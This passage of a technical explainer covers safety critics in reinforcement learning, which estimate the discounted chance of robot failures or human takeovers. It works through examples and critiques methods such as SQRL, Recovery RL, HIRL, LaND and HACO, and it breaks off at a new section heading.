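# Safety critics trained on failures and on human takeovers

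## What a safety critic predicts

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a particular bad event is if an agent takes a given action now. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent, often a robot, learns by acting and observing the results. A control program can check the estimate before the agent acts and block or replace the action if the estimate is too high.

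Some safety critics learn from failures, which are events the designer wants the agent to avoid, such as a collision or a toppled object. Others learn from takeovers, in which a human supervisor overrides the agent or takes control from it, usually to prevent a failure. Both kinds use the same mathematics, which requires only a few ideas from reinforcement learning.

### Why trial and error needs a warning

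At each step the agent is in some state, which for a mobile robot might be its position, its speed and the obstacles nearby. The agent picks an action using a rule called its policy. A policy may be partly random, so that the agent goes left with one probability and right with another. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to a state where the interaction ends.

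Much of the field uses a quantity written Q(s, a). *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines it as the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s, takes action a and then follows its policy. Researchers call a function that learns to estimate such a quantity a critic, because it evaluates the policy's actions. A safety critic estimates how dangerous an action is, without considering the reward.

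An agent that learns by trial finds out what an action does by taking it. This does little harm in a video game. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime. The designer could subtract some reward for every spill, but the robot would receive that penalty only after spilling the milk.

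A warning at the last moment may come too late. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which will hit the wall whatever anyone does. A useful warning has to come earlier, before anything has gone wrong.

A designer could perhaps list those states by hand for a welding robot in a fenced cell. But *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that robots in less orderly places meet situations that nobody can specify in advance, and that they cannot rely on continuous human supervision to resolve each one. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) adds that it is easy to recognise that a robot has fallen, but much harder to write down beforehand the conditions that lead to a fall. So the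 designer supplies a yes-or-no label for the fall itself, and the critic learns from experience which conditions lead to it.

### The definition

A safety critic's value Q(s, a) is the discounted probability that a chosen event occurs, now or later, if the agent takes action a in state s and a chosen policy acts from then on. The event can be anything that either is or is not occurring in a given state, and e(s) is 1 if it is occurring in state s and 0 if it is not.

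"Discounted" means that later events count for less. An event that first occurs k steps from now has weight γ^k, where the risk discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the event ever occurs. A designer can set the risk discount separately from the discount that reinforcement learning usually applies to rewards.

Adding up every possible future is hopeless in practice, but the definition folds into a relation between one step and the next:

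Q(s, a) = e(s) + (1 − e(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over any randomness in both. If the event is occurring, e(s) is 1, the second term vanishes, and Q is 1. Otherwise, Q equals the average Q one step later, multiplied by the discount factor. Srinivasan et al. and Thananjeyan et al. use the same recursion.

The factor (1 − e) makes the recursion stop at the event. This is partly for a practical reason, since both groups end the episode when a failure occurs and there is no later step to average over. The factor also keeps Q a probability. Without it, if a robot fell and its label stayed at 1 on every later step, a risk discount of 0.8 would give a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

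*General Value Function Networks* (2018) makes the same distinction with a harmless event, a driving agent seeing the colour red. If discounting continues as usual after a sighting, the prediction measures how often the agent will see red, but if the sum ends at the first sighting, it measures the chance that the agent will see red at all.

To learn Q, the program stores transitions, each consisting of the state, the action, the label and the next state. For each transition, it computes the right-hand side of the recursion with its current estimates and moves the left-hand side towards the result. In practice, the critic is a neural network trained to reduce the squared gap between the two sides. A delayed copy of the network computes the right-hand side so that the target does not shift at every update. Srinivasan and colleagues note that an ordinary classifier would not be enough, because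 it would learn only whether a single moment is unsafe.

Knowledge of the event therefore spreads backwards from the place where it happened. Murphy gives a small example that uses a reward instead of a failure. An agent moves through three positions in a row and gets a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, with a discount of 0.9. After the first episode, only the last position has a value above zero. The middle position gets 0.9 in the second episode, and the first position gets 0.81 in the third. A safety critic works the same way, so it has nothing to pass back until the event has occurred at least once in its data.

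### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a robot stands one, two or three steps from a ledge. At each step it goes forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise turns away for good. The event to predict is a fall.

From one step away, the robot falls if it goes forward once, so the chance of falling is 0.5. From two steps away, it has to go forward twice in a row, so the chance is 0.25, and from three steps away it is 0.125.

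With the risk discount now set to 0.8, we can work outwards from the fall. A fallen robot has value 1. One step from the ledge, going forward leads to the fall, so Q for "forward" is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, while Q for "turn away" is 0. The policy picks each action half the time, so the average is 0.4. Two steps away, "forward" leads to that position, so its Q is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the average is 0.16. Three steps away, Q for "forward" is 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128 and the average is 0.064.

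| Steps from the ledge | Chance of falling, no discount | Critic's value averaged over both actions, discount 0.8 | Critic's value for "forward", discount 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.128 |

The averages describe how dangerous a position is for this robot. A program would check the values for "forward" before letting the robot take the step.

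These figures depend on where the label is attached. Here it belongs to the state, so a fall on the next step already carries one factor of 0.8. *Assured RL* (2020), which works without a discount, attaches the damage to the move from one state to the next. Adding a discount of 0.8 to that version would give averages of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08 for the same robot and ledge. Comparing numbers from two critics therefore requires knowing which convention each one follows.

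### What the discount does to the estimate

The discount makes every estimate lower than the true chance, especially for distant dangers. The critic's estimate is 80 per cent of the real risk one step from the ledge, but only about half of it three steps away. Murphy interprets a discount of γ as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. Under that interpretation, 0.064 is a correct probability for a robot whose episode has a one-in-five chance of ending at each step for unrelated reasons. The typical horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or five steps for a discount of 0.8. For a robot that acts ten times a second with a discount of 0.95, the horizon is about two seconds.

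The shrinkage matters when a program uses the critic to block actions. The user sets a risk threshold, and the program blocks or replaces any action whose value is above it. *MESA* (2021) lists this filtering as one of two uses for a safety critic, along with constraining the policy while it learns. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a robot is three steps from the ledge. Without a discount, "forward" has a value of 0.25, so the program blocks it. With a discount of 0.8, the value is 0.128, so the program allows it.

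The ranking of dangers can also change. A certain fall in ten steps gets a value of about 0.11, lower than the 0.16 for a one-in-five chance of falling on the next step. That order makes some sense, since the robot may still change course during those ten steps, but it means the output is not a plain probability.

Srinivasan and colleagues use discounting to limit how far back the failure signal travels. Discounting also ensures that the recursion has only one solution, as the ledge example shows. A robot that has turned away for good stays in a harmless state forever, and for that state the recursion reduces to Q = γ × Q. With γ = 0.8, the only solution is zero, which is the correct value. With γ = 1, every number is a solution, so the recursion does not correct a critic that starts with a wrong guess for that state.

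Castellano and colleagues study a yes-or-no version of the recursion without a discount and find the same defect, that "everything is unsafe" satisfies it. To fix this, they give the critic some states that the designer already knows to be safe. They also object to the usual practice of discounting, because a discount makes the critic less accurate and designers compensate with a stricter threshold that keeps the agent from exploring. The objection seems fair, though their own test is preliminary and uses a simulated pendulum, and their theory assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state.

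### The answer depends on who acts next

Danger, as defined above, depends on the state, the action and the policy that acts afterwards, and the policy can matter more than the other two.

Suppose the robot is two steps from the ledge and goes forward once. If the half-and-half policy then continues, the critic's value is 0.32. If a careful policy that always turns away makes the next decision instead, the value is 0. If a reckless policy that always goes forward takes over, the fall is certain and the value is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The state and action are the same in all three cases, so the values differ only because of the policy that follows. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly treats the chance of reaching a failure as a measure of how safe it is to follow a given policy from a given state.

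This complicates training, because a learning agent changes its policy all the time, and its stored experience mixes clumsy early behaviour with better later behaviour. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic that learns from the whole mixture becomes too pessimistic, because a cautious action looks unsafe if risky actions followed it in the old data. They instead train the critic for a policy that never takes an action the critic scores above the threshold, and they use a smaller store of recent runs. The critic shapes this policy and the policy determines what the critic should output, so they update the two in turn. A critic that learned while a careful policy was acting will make the opposite error and be too optimistic about a reckless one.

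Some researchers avoid the dependence on the current policy by assuming that an optimal controller takes over. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) uses a value that measures how close to failure the system will come if a controller that avoids failure optimally acts from now on. By that standard, every position on firm ground near the ledge is safe, because the robot can always turn away, and only a step forward from the last position is fatal. This value is the right one for deciding whether rescue is still possible, but it is a poor guide to whether the robot is about to fall under its current policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues both estimate the chance of failure under the policy that is actually acting.

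### Two choices for the event

The recursion also works when e is something other than a fall, and e doesn't have to be bad. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) uses predictions of the same general kind to estimate, side by side, the chance that a machine will reach each of several kinds of breakdown. Safety critics have mostly used one of two events, a failure or a human takeover.

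If e marks an observed failure, the critic is a failure critic, and its value is the discounted chance that the robot will fall, crash or break something. If e marks a takeover by a human supervisor, it is a takeover critic, and its value is the discounted chance that the supervisor will step in. The two values can differ widely in the same state, because a supervisor may take over out of nervousness when no failure would have followed, or be too distracted to step in before the robot falls.

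Which critic is more useful to a designer depends on its caution, the effort and damage involved in collecting its data, and how well it transfers. Caution is how early the critic raises an alarm and how often it raises a false one. From three steps away, the robot at the ledge falls in one run out of eight, so collecting a hundred falls takes about eight hundred runs and leaves a hundred damaged robots. Collecting takeovers spares the robot but takes up the time of a person who has to watch. Transfer is whether the critic still gives good estimates for a new agent, task or supervisor. The ledge example gives some reason to doubt that it will, because replacing the half-and-half policy with the reckless one doubled the correct value two steps out without any change to the robot's surroundings.

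## Critics trained on observed failures

A failure critic must be trained on failures, and the agent needs a rule for responding to its predictions. Two methods from 2020 use nearly the same critic and differ mainly in that rule. SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) removes risky actions from the agent's choices, while Recovery RL switches to a second policy when the agent proposes a risky action.

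### SQRL removes risky actions

In SQRL, developed by Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent first practises an easier task in an environment where failures do little harm. This pretraining produces a policy and a failure critic. During fine-tuning, the agent learns the task the designer cares about while the critic restricts its actions.

The restriction is a mask. If the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and the risk threshold is ε, the masked policy is

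π̄(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Z(s) is the total probability of the remaining actions, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the ledge example, the robot two steps from the edge goes forward or turns away with equal probability, and the critic's values for these actions are 0.32 and 0. With a threshold of 0.1, the mask removes "forward", so the robot always turns away.

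A robot that sends continuous commands to its motors has too many possible actions to check one by one. The program therefore draws a batch of candidates from the policy, discards those whose critic value is above the threshold and picks from the rest, favouring those more probable under the policy. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest value. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these fallback actions usually steadied the robot but left it little chance to earn reward for the rest of the episode.

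During pretraining the program searches for actions just below the threshold, because the critic learns most from these about where safe behaviour ends. During fine-tuning it also penalises the policy for proposing actions with high critic values, so that the mask removes fewer actions over time.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a lemma about this mask: the discounted probability that the masked policy will fail is at most ε. The core of the argument is short. The risk in a state is the average of the critic's values over the actions the policy may take there, and if each of those values is at most ε, so is their average. The lemma rests on four assumptions, which the researchers say they make for the analysis but not in their experiments:

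- The critic gives the true discounted probability of failure for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- An action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with a probability above ε.
- The pretraining data cover every state and action that comes up in fine-tuning.
- In every safe state, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another safe state.

A neural network trained on limited data will not meet the first assumption exactly. The second excludes small risks. If ε is 0.1, for example, no action may have a one-in-twenty chance of causing an immediate fall. The third is hardest to meet when a new task takes the robot somewhere new, and the method is meant for new tasks. The fourth seems too weak as written, because it allows a state in which every action has a nine-in-ten chance of leading to a fall. In that state, the mask removes every action and leaves nothing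 to average. The program then uses the least bad candidate, which the lemma does not cover.

Even where the lemma holds, it bounds only a discounted probability. Srinivasan and colleagues use a default risk discount of 0.7, so a certain fall seven steps ahead has a value of about 0.08, which is below their default threshold of 0.1. The critic's value crosses the threshold only when the fall is six steps away.

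The program also departs from the theory when it trains the critic. The critic should estimate the risk of the masked policy, but the program draws the next action from the unmasked policy when it computes the recursion's target. Srinivasan and colleagues did this because a new critic rates most actions as dangerous, so a mask based on it would discard safe actions too. The lemma therefore gives a reason to expect masking to help, but the evidence that it does comes from simulated tasks, where SQRL had fewer failures than ordinary reinforcement learning.

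### Recovery RL, step by step

A mask can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. Early in learning, a policy trained to earn reward may head straight for an obstacle, and every candidate in the batch may be dangerous. Adding a penalty for risk changes the proposals, but a single policy then has to balance two goals that often conflict. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a separate policy for each goal. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce the critic's estimate of risk.

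Before the agent starts its task, the designer collects a fixed offline set of transitions that includes failures but need not include any successes at the task. The program pretrains both the critic and the recovery policy on this set, using the recursion for discounted risk to train the critic.

The recovery policy comes in two versions. The model-free version is a neural network that learns to output the action with the lowest critic value. The model-based version learns to predict how the state will change and uses those predictions to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk over the next 5 to 15 steps, depending on the task. It carries out the first action and then plans again.

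Once the agent starts learning its task, the critic scores every action the task policy proposes. If the score is at or below the risk threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the robot is two steps from the ledge. The task policy proposes "forward", the critic scores it 0.32, and the recovery policy turns the robot away. The program stores two records of this step. The record for the critic and the recovery policy contains the action the robot took, "turn away", and notes that the robot did not fall. The record for the task policy contains the action it proposed, "forward", along with the reward and the next state the robot actually reached.

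This relabelling records "go forward", although the robot never did, because the gate and the recovery policy are part of the task policy's surroundings. In those surroundings, trying to go forward near a ledge makes the robot turn round. If the record contained "turn away", the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling in one simulated task, the agent rarely succeeded. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe learning methods in simulated driving, also stores both actions for this reason.

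Because of relabelling, however, the task policy never learns that going forward would have caused a fall. It learns to stop proposing the action only if being overridden lowers its reward. The project page of Thananjeyan and colleagues shows an example in a maze. Early in training, the agent moves back and forth as the task policy steers it toward the walls and the recovery policy steers it away. Later the task policy finds a route to the goal and seldom triggers the gate. A designer who then removed the gate would have little assurance that the task policy avoids walls in parts of the maze where the gate had always protected it.

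All three learners update as the agent gathers experience. The offline transitions remain in the critic's store, so the critic still has failures to learn from when the agent has almost stopped failing. In driving, *SafeRL-Kit* instead lets episodes continue after a failure, because ending them at the first failure kept the agents from learning to drive. It keeps the factor in the recursion that stops the sum at a failure, so the critic's values still cannot exceed 1.

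The updates can also change what the critic estimates. Thananjeyan and colleagues train it on the behaviour of the whole agent, including the gate and the recovery policy. If the recovery policy never fails, the correct value of "forward" from two steps away is 0 rather than 0.32, because the gate will still stop the robot at the last position. An exact critic would therefore let the robot go up to the ledge and rely on a single rescue there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) argues that in practice the critic begins by overestimating the risk, because the task policy is still untrained during pretraining.

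### Making failures on purpose

Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately caused failures to fill the offline set. For the navigation tasks, they placed a simulated point robot at various spots and drove it into the nearest obstacle. They did much the same with a real surgical robot, moving the tip of its arm towards the closest obstacle from starting points on both sides of the workspace.

For the tasks with blocks, a simple controller guided a gripper towards a red block. Once the gripper was close enough to knock something over, the controller added random noise to the gripper's movements. A failure meant that at least one block had tilted by 15 degrees or more. On the surgical robot, a separate neural network estimated from the motor currents and joint positions whether the arm had hit something, and this estimate served as the failure label.

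An earlier preprint by Thananjeyan and colleagues gives the example of a person gently tipping over a glass to show a robot what a failure looks like, so that the robot does not have to learn this by smashing the glass.

Staged failures may differ from those the agent would cause itself. An agent learning to reach a goal doesn't usually steer for the nearest wall, and it may fail in places the staged runs never visited. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding noise to the policy about to be improved and recording how it fails. These failures resemble those the policy is likely to have later, when it explores. On a real robot arm, instead of adding noise, a person steered the arm by remote control into the expected kinds of failure, which took 10 to 20 minutes per task.

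### What the gains measure

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated domains, with ten runs in each. Three were two-dimensional navigation tasks, and the fourth was a maze that the agent saw only through images. In the fifth, Object Extraction, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling any block. The sixth was a version of the same task with an added arm that moved in and out of the way. They also tested each method in three runs on a surgical robot, whose arm had to reach a target without touching obstacles, guided by an overhead camera.

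Their measure of success is a ratio:

(successes + 1) / (failures + 1)

Adding 1 avoids division by zero. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in the simulated domains and 3 times better on the robot.

One agent's ratio can be 20 times higher than another's even though it had one-eleventh as many failures. For example, an agent with 99 successes and 9 failures scores 10, while an agent with 49 successes and 99 failures scores 0.5. The ratio is also unstable when failures are rare. With 99 successes, a single failure halves the score from 100 to 50, which matters when there are only three runs on a robot.

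The ratio also excludes failures in the offline set, which for the surgical robot contained 649 transitions with a failure. It includes only those that occur while the agent is learning its task. The comparison between methods is still fair, because every method with a safety critic received the same offline set, but a designer who wants to know the total damage would need to count the offline failures too.

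The multiples also don't measure the benefit of having a failure critic, because four of the five earlier safe methods in the simulations used the same pretrained critic. Those four, which included a version of SQRL, put the critic's estimate in the objective of a single policy. The results support only the narrower conclusion that, given the same critic, a gate with a separate recovery policy worked better than training one policy to balance reward and risk. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with just two alternatives, an agent that ignored failures and one that weighed risk against reward in a single policy.

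The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the task and on the version of the method. In Object Extraction, for example, only the model-based recovery policy did clearly better than the earlier methods. The earlier preprint claimed gains of 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on the surgical robot, where the task was to avoid an invisible forbidden zone instead of physical obstacles. The project page still gives those figures. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise the ratio, so each had a chance to do well on it, but a designer who cares much more about failures than successes might have tuned them differently. They also say that where Recovery RL had more failures than a competitor, it had more successes.

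### No alarm, or a failed rescue

When an agent with a gate fails, either the critic did not detect the danger or the recovery policy did not prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked how often the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred.

| Domain | Recovery already active, model-free | Recovery already active, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
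| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

The table omits the other two navigation tasks, where failures were too rare for the shares to mean much. For one of these tasks, the published figures give a share of 100 per cent, although their caption reports no failures.

In Object Extraction, the critic raised an alarm before nearly every failure, but the robot still toppled a block. On the surgical robot, the critic raised no alarm before any failure, and Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that it was the weak point there. With a moving obstacle, the model-based version raised no alarm in 73 per cent of its failures, so a better recovery policy alone could not have prevented most of them.

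The high figures do not show that the critic was accurate. A critic that raised an alarm at every step would score 100 per cent, because the recovery policy would always be in control. A designer would also need to know how often the critic raised an alarm when no failure would have followed, but the breakdown covers only runs that ended in failure.

A late alarm can also cause a failure to be attributed to the recovery policy when no driver could have prevented it. If the critic first raises an alarm when the car is one metre from the wall at 100 miles per hour, the recovery policy takes control, brakes and crashes. The failure counts against the recovery policy because it was active at the moment of the crash. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that they attribute failures after late alarms in this way.

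The share of failures without an alarm is therefore the minimum share attributable to the critic. In Object Extraction, the critic missed at least 2 to 5 per cent of failures, and it may have raised the alarm too late in some of the others. Separating late alarms from failed rescues would require recording when each alarm began and working out whether the best possible controller could still have avoided the failure from that point.

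Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high shares encouraging. They suggest that the program could call a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. That would help only if the alarm left the person enough time to react, which the breakdown does not measure.

A recovery policy can choose a bad action even when the alarm comes in time, because it relies on the same critic that raised the alarm. Suppose ten actions all carry a true risk of 0.3, but the critic's estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. A policy that minimizes estimated risk will choose the action rated 0.1, which is the one the critic underestimates most. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes this problem for critics that learn from a fixed log. A search over all possible actions reaches some that are unlike anything in the log, and the critic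 underestimates their risk.

Recovery RL partly guards against this by training two critics and using the higher estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues also suspect that planning several steps ahead helps the model-based version compensate for errors in the critic, which would explain why that version does better in Object Extraction. The recovery policy can also be taught from examples of successful rescues. Li and colleagues do this, and *SEVI* (2026) keeps its recovery policy close to corrections that a person demonstrated near the point of failure.

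Li and colleagues also tested the critic and the recovery policy separately. Their critic uses a learned model of the surroundings to predict failures over the next few steps. In four simulated tasks, they replaced it with a critic of the kind used in Recovery RL and left the rest of the system unchanged. In another test, they kept their critic and replaced the recovery policy with a planner that used the learned model to search for safe actions. The figures are the average number of episodes with a failure in a million steps of learning.

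| Task | Full system | Critic from Recovery RL | Planner instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both replacements increased the average number of failures in every task. Using the older critic led to 92 per cent more failures in the task with the rolling ball, and replacing the recovery policy increased failures there even more. The differences in the task with the vase are small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of which part matters more.

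Li and colleagues report that, on a real robot arm, their system had 73.1 per cent fewer failures on average than the same learning method without a critic or recovery policy. That figure comes from three tasks with 50 training episodes each, and it counts failed steps, so a long failure can weigh more than a short one. In simulation, even the full system failed in hundreds or thousands of episodes.

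### Someone has to let the failures happen

The basic objection to failure critics is that training them requires allowing the failures they are meant to prevent. Learning from a fixed log does not remove the problem. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) uses only recorded data, but it must assume that the data includes failures as well as safe behaviour.

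Defenders of the approach reply that the failures need not happen while the robot is doing its intended task. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting them in simulation, with a slow-moving robot, with a person present, or from existing data such as car accident records. Thananjeyan and colleagues add that the robot may already have failed while doing other tasks in the same place, and that those failures can also go into the offline dataset.

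Training the critic on mild failures works well for a robot that pushes blocks, where a toppled block wastes only a few seconds. It works less well where a serious failure has no mild equivalent. A slow collision may teach the critic where the obstacles are but little about how early a fast robot must brake. A simulator can supply fast collisions without damage, but only the kinds its designers thought to model. Accident records may leave out the sensor readings and actions that the critic needs.

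*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) also draws on past operation or simulation, but a person decides what counts as unsafe. The person watches the robot and stops the run when its behaviour looks dangerous, which may be before anything has gone wrong. The person can also go back through a recording and mark a moment several steps before the failure. Either way, the warning system learns how cautious that person is, as well as what is dangerous for the robot.

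## Critics trained on human takeovers

A takeover critic uses the same recursion as a failure critic, but its label e is 1 at the step where a supervisor takes control from the agent and 0 at every other step.

Only the start of a takeover counts, because once the supervisor is in control, the actions are no longer the agent's and give little evidence of where its policy leads. When the supervisor hands control back, the program can treat what follows as a new run, so a single episode can supply several takeovers.

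The critic's value depends on the supervisor as much as on the agent. Suppose the robot is three steps from the ledge and goes forward once, with a risk discount of 0.8. Its policy is either the half-and-half one or the reckless one, which always goes forward. The table gives the correct value of "forward" under different supervisors, assuming nobody takes over after the robot falls.

| Supervisor | Half-and-half robot | Reckless robot |
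|---|---|---|
| Takes over two steps from the ledge | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Takes over one step from the ledge | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Takes over one step from the ledge, but notices only one time in four | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The most cautious supervisor acts before the two robots begin to behave differently, so both get the same value. The values are lowest with the distracted supervisor, even though this is the only case in which the robot can fall. A low value may therefore mean that the robot is safe or that the supervisor isn't watching closely.

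Most systems that learn from takeovers depart from this definition somewhere, mainly in how much of the future their estimate covers.

### A classifier of the present action

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games and block any action the person judged catastrophic. They call the scheme HIRL, for human intervention reinforcement learning. When the person blocks an action, a safe action replaces it, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the game's reward. At each step, the program stores the state, the agent's proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

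A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions. Once it does well on examples held back from training, it replaces the person and does the blocking itself.

The Blocker is an ordinary classifier that estimates, without recursion, whether the person would block this action in this state. The recursion gives the same result if the label belongs to the action and the discount is 0, because later steps then don't count. Srinivasan and colleagues rejected plain classifiers for failures because they judge only a single moment. A single moment is enough for the Blocker because the person has already looked ahead, and the label marks an action that is about to cause trouble.

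This works only if a last-moment correction is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues call such catastrophes "locally avoidable" and studied only those. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, which it can avoid by moving up just in time. Losing a point would have been a much harder case, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not die on the first level.

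The researchers accepted false alarms to keep misses rare. A designer can start with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, then raise it until the agent can learn the game.

Two of the researchers watched for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with HIRL caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

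Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that were penalised for catastrophes after the person left but had no Blocker to stop them. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but their rate never seemed to approach zero. In Pong, the researchers attributed this to forgetting. This is good evidence that blocking prevents catastrophes that penalties alone do not. The two perfect scores are weaker evidence about takeover critics in general, because the researchers chose catastrophes that were easy to recognise, and all of them could occur from the start of the game, while the person was still there. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the same method would require a person to watch for at least a year in a game with more places to fall.

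### A prediction over a planning horizon

A car or a delivery robot often needs more than one time step of warning. Companies that test such machines already employ people to watch them, and the companies record each disengagement, when the person switches off the robot's autonomy. Developers normally use these records to find faults. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used disengagements as training labels for a small wheeled robot that drove along sidewalks.

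A person followed the robot with a remote control and disengaged the autonomy when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The labels therefore mix takeovers with failures that had already happened. After each disengagement, the person put the robot back on the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again. In six hours the robot covered 17.4 km, with 1,926 disengagements.

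The network in LaND (learning to navigate from disengagements) takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. For each step of the plan, it outputs the probability that the person will have disengaged the robot by then. The robot compares many plans, picks the one with the lowest sum of probabilities, carries out its first command and plans again. Adding a second term to this sum can steer the robot towards a goal, but the researchers set that term to zero because their routes had no junctions.

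Near a disengagement, the recorded sequence is shorter than the plan, so the program fills the gap with randomly chosen actions and labels every remaining step as disengaged. Earlier disengagements therefore count more, much as they would with a discount. In a five-step plan, if disengagement is certain at the second step, the probabilities are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. If it is certain at the fifth step, the total is 1, and if it comes at the sixth, the total is 0.

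The plan specifies the robot's next actions, so the estimate, unlike Q, does not depend on which policy acts over those steps, but it still depends on the person with the remote control.

LaND averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements on 2.3 km of sidewalk that was not in the training data. An imitation learner, trained to copy the recorded steering, averaged 13.4 metres, and a reinforcement-learning method averaged 2.0. A third of LaND's runs went further than 50 metres, and none of the other methods' runs did. When Kahn and colleagues let LaND drive another 1.3 km and added those data to its training, its average on that same stretch rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. This result shows little about performance on new routes, because LaND had already trained on the stretch where it was tested.

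The label alone cannot explain the advantage, because the reinforcement-learning method trained on the same data and received a reward of −1 for every disengagement. That method may have done poorly partly because the researchers had to rebuild it without the original code, and because it learned from a fixed log instead of from its own trial and error. The imitation learner was not trained on the last two metres before a disengagement, so it had little chance to learn from mistakes.

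### A value learned by recursion

A planning horizon ignores everything beyond its last step, whereas a recursion can carry the warning further back. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used one to train a car in a driving simulator. In their method, HACO, a person sits at a steering wheel, takes over when the car gets into difficulty and drives until the danger has passed. The program learns an intervention value:

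Q_int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ × E[Q_int(s′, a′)]

The agent incurs a cost C at the first step of a takeover, and C is 0 at all other steps. Q_int sums the discounted costs of all future takeovers, not just the first, so it can exceed 1.

The cost depends on how far the agent and the person disagree:

C(s, a) = 1 − cosine similarity between the agent's action and the person's action

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals, that can be treated as an arrow. The cosine similarity is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When both the agent and the person steer straight ahead, the cost is 2 if the agent accelerates while the person brakes. The cost is 0 if both accelerate, even if the person presses the pedal far more gently, because the cosine doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths.

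People react late, so a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, though simpler, would penalise the agent even when it is already correcting its mistake. Suppose the car drifts to the right and has just begun to steer back when the person grabs the wheel and also steers left. With the cosine, the penalty is almost zero because the agent and the person are both steering left.

HACO uses no reward from the simulator. A second value function learns to rate the person's action above the one it replaced, and the policy learns to maximise that value minus Q_int, with a bonus for trying varied actions. After 30,000 training steps, about 8,300 of them driven by the person, the car reached its destination in 83 per cent of test drives on new roads. The best ordinary reinforcement learner reached 82 per cent after a million steps.

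The main benefit of human takeovers was safety during training. HACO had about 30 collisions and similar violations in total, against nearly 2,800 for that learner. In tests without a human driver, HACO was no safer than the other learner, with 0.79 violations per drive against 0.73.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to traffic. It keeps an intervention value for takeovers and subtracts a second one for disturbance to the cars behind. The program calculates the disturbance by predicting how the following drivers' average speed will change if the agent's car holds its present action for a short time. The agent can therefore be penalized for braking sharply even if the person in the car doesn't object.

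Huang and colleagues bound the risk during training by assuming that the person rarely chooses an unsafe action after taking over, and rarely fails to take over when the agent chooses one. Neither assumption limits how often the person takes over when nothing is wrong, so training can be safe even if the takeover value predicts danger poorly.

### Takeovers as the only reward

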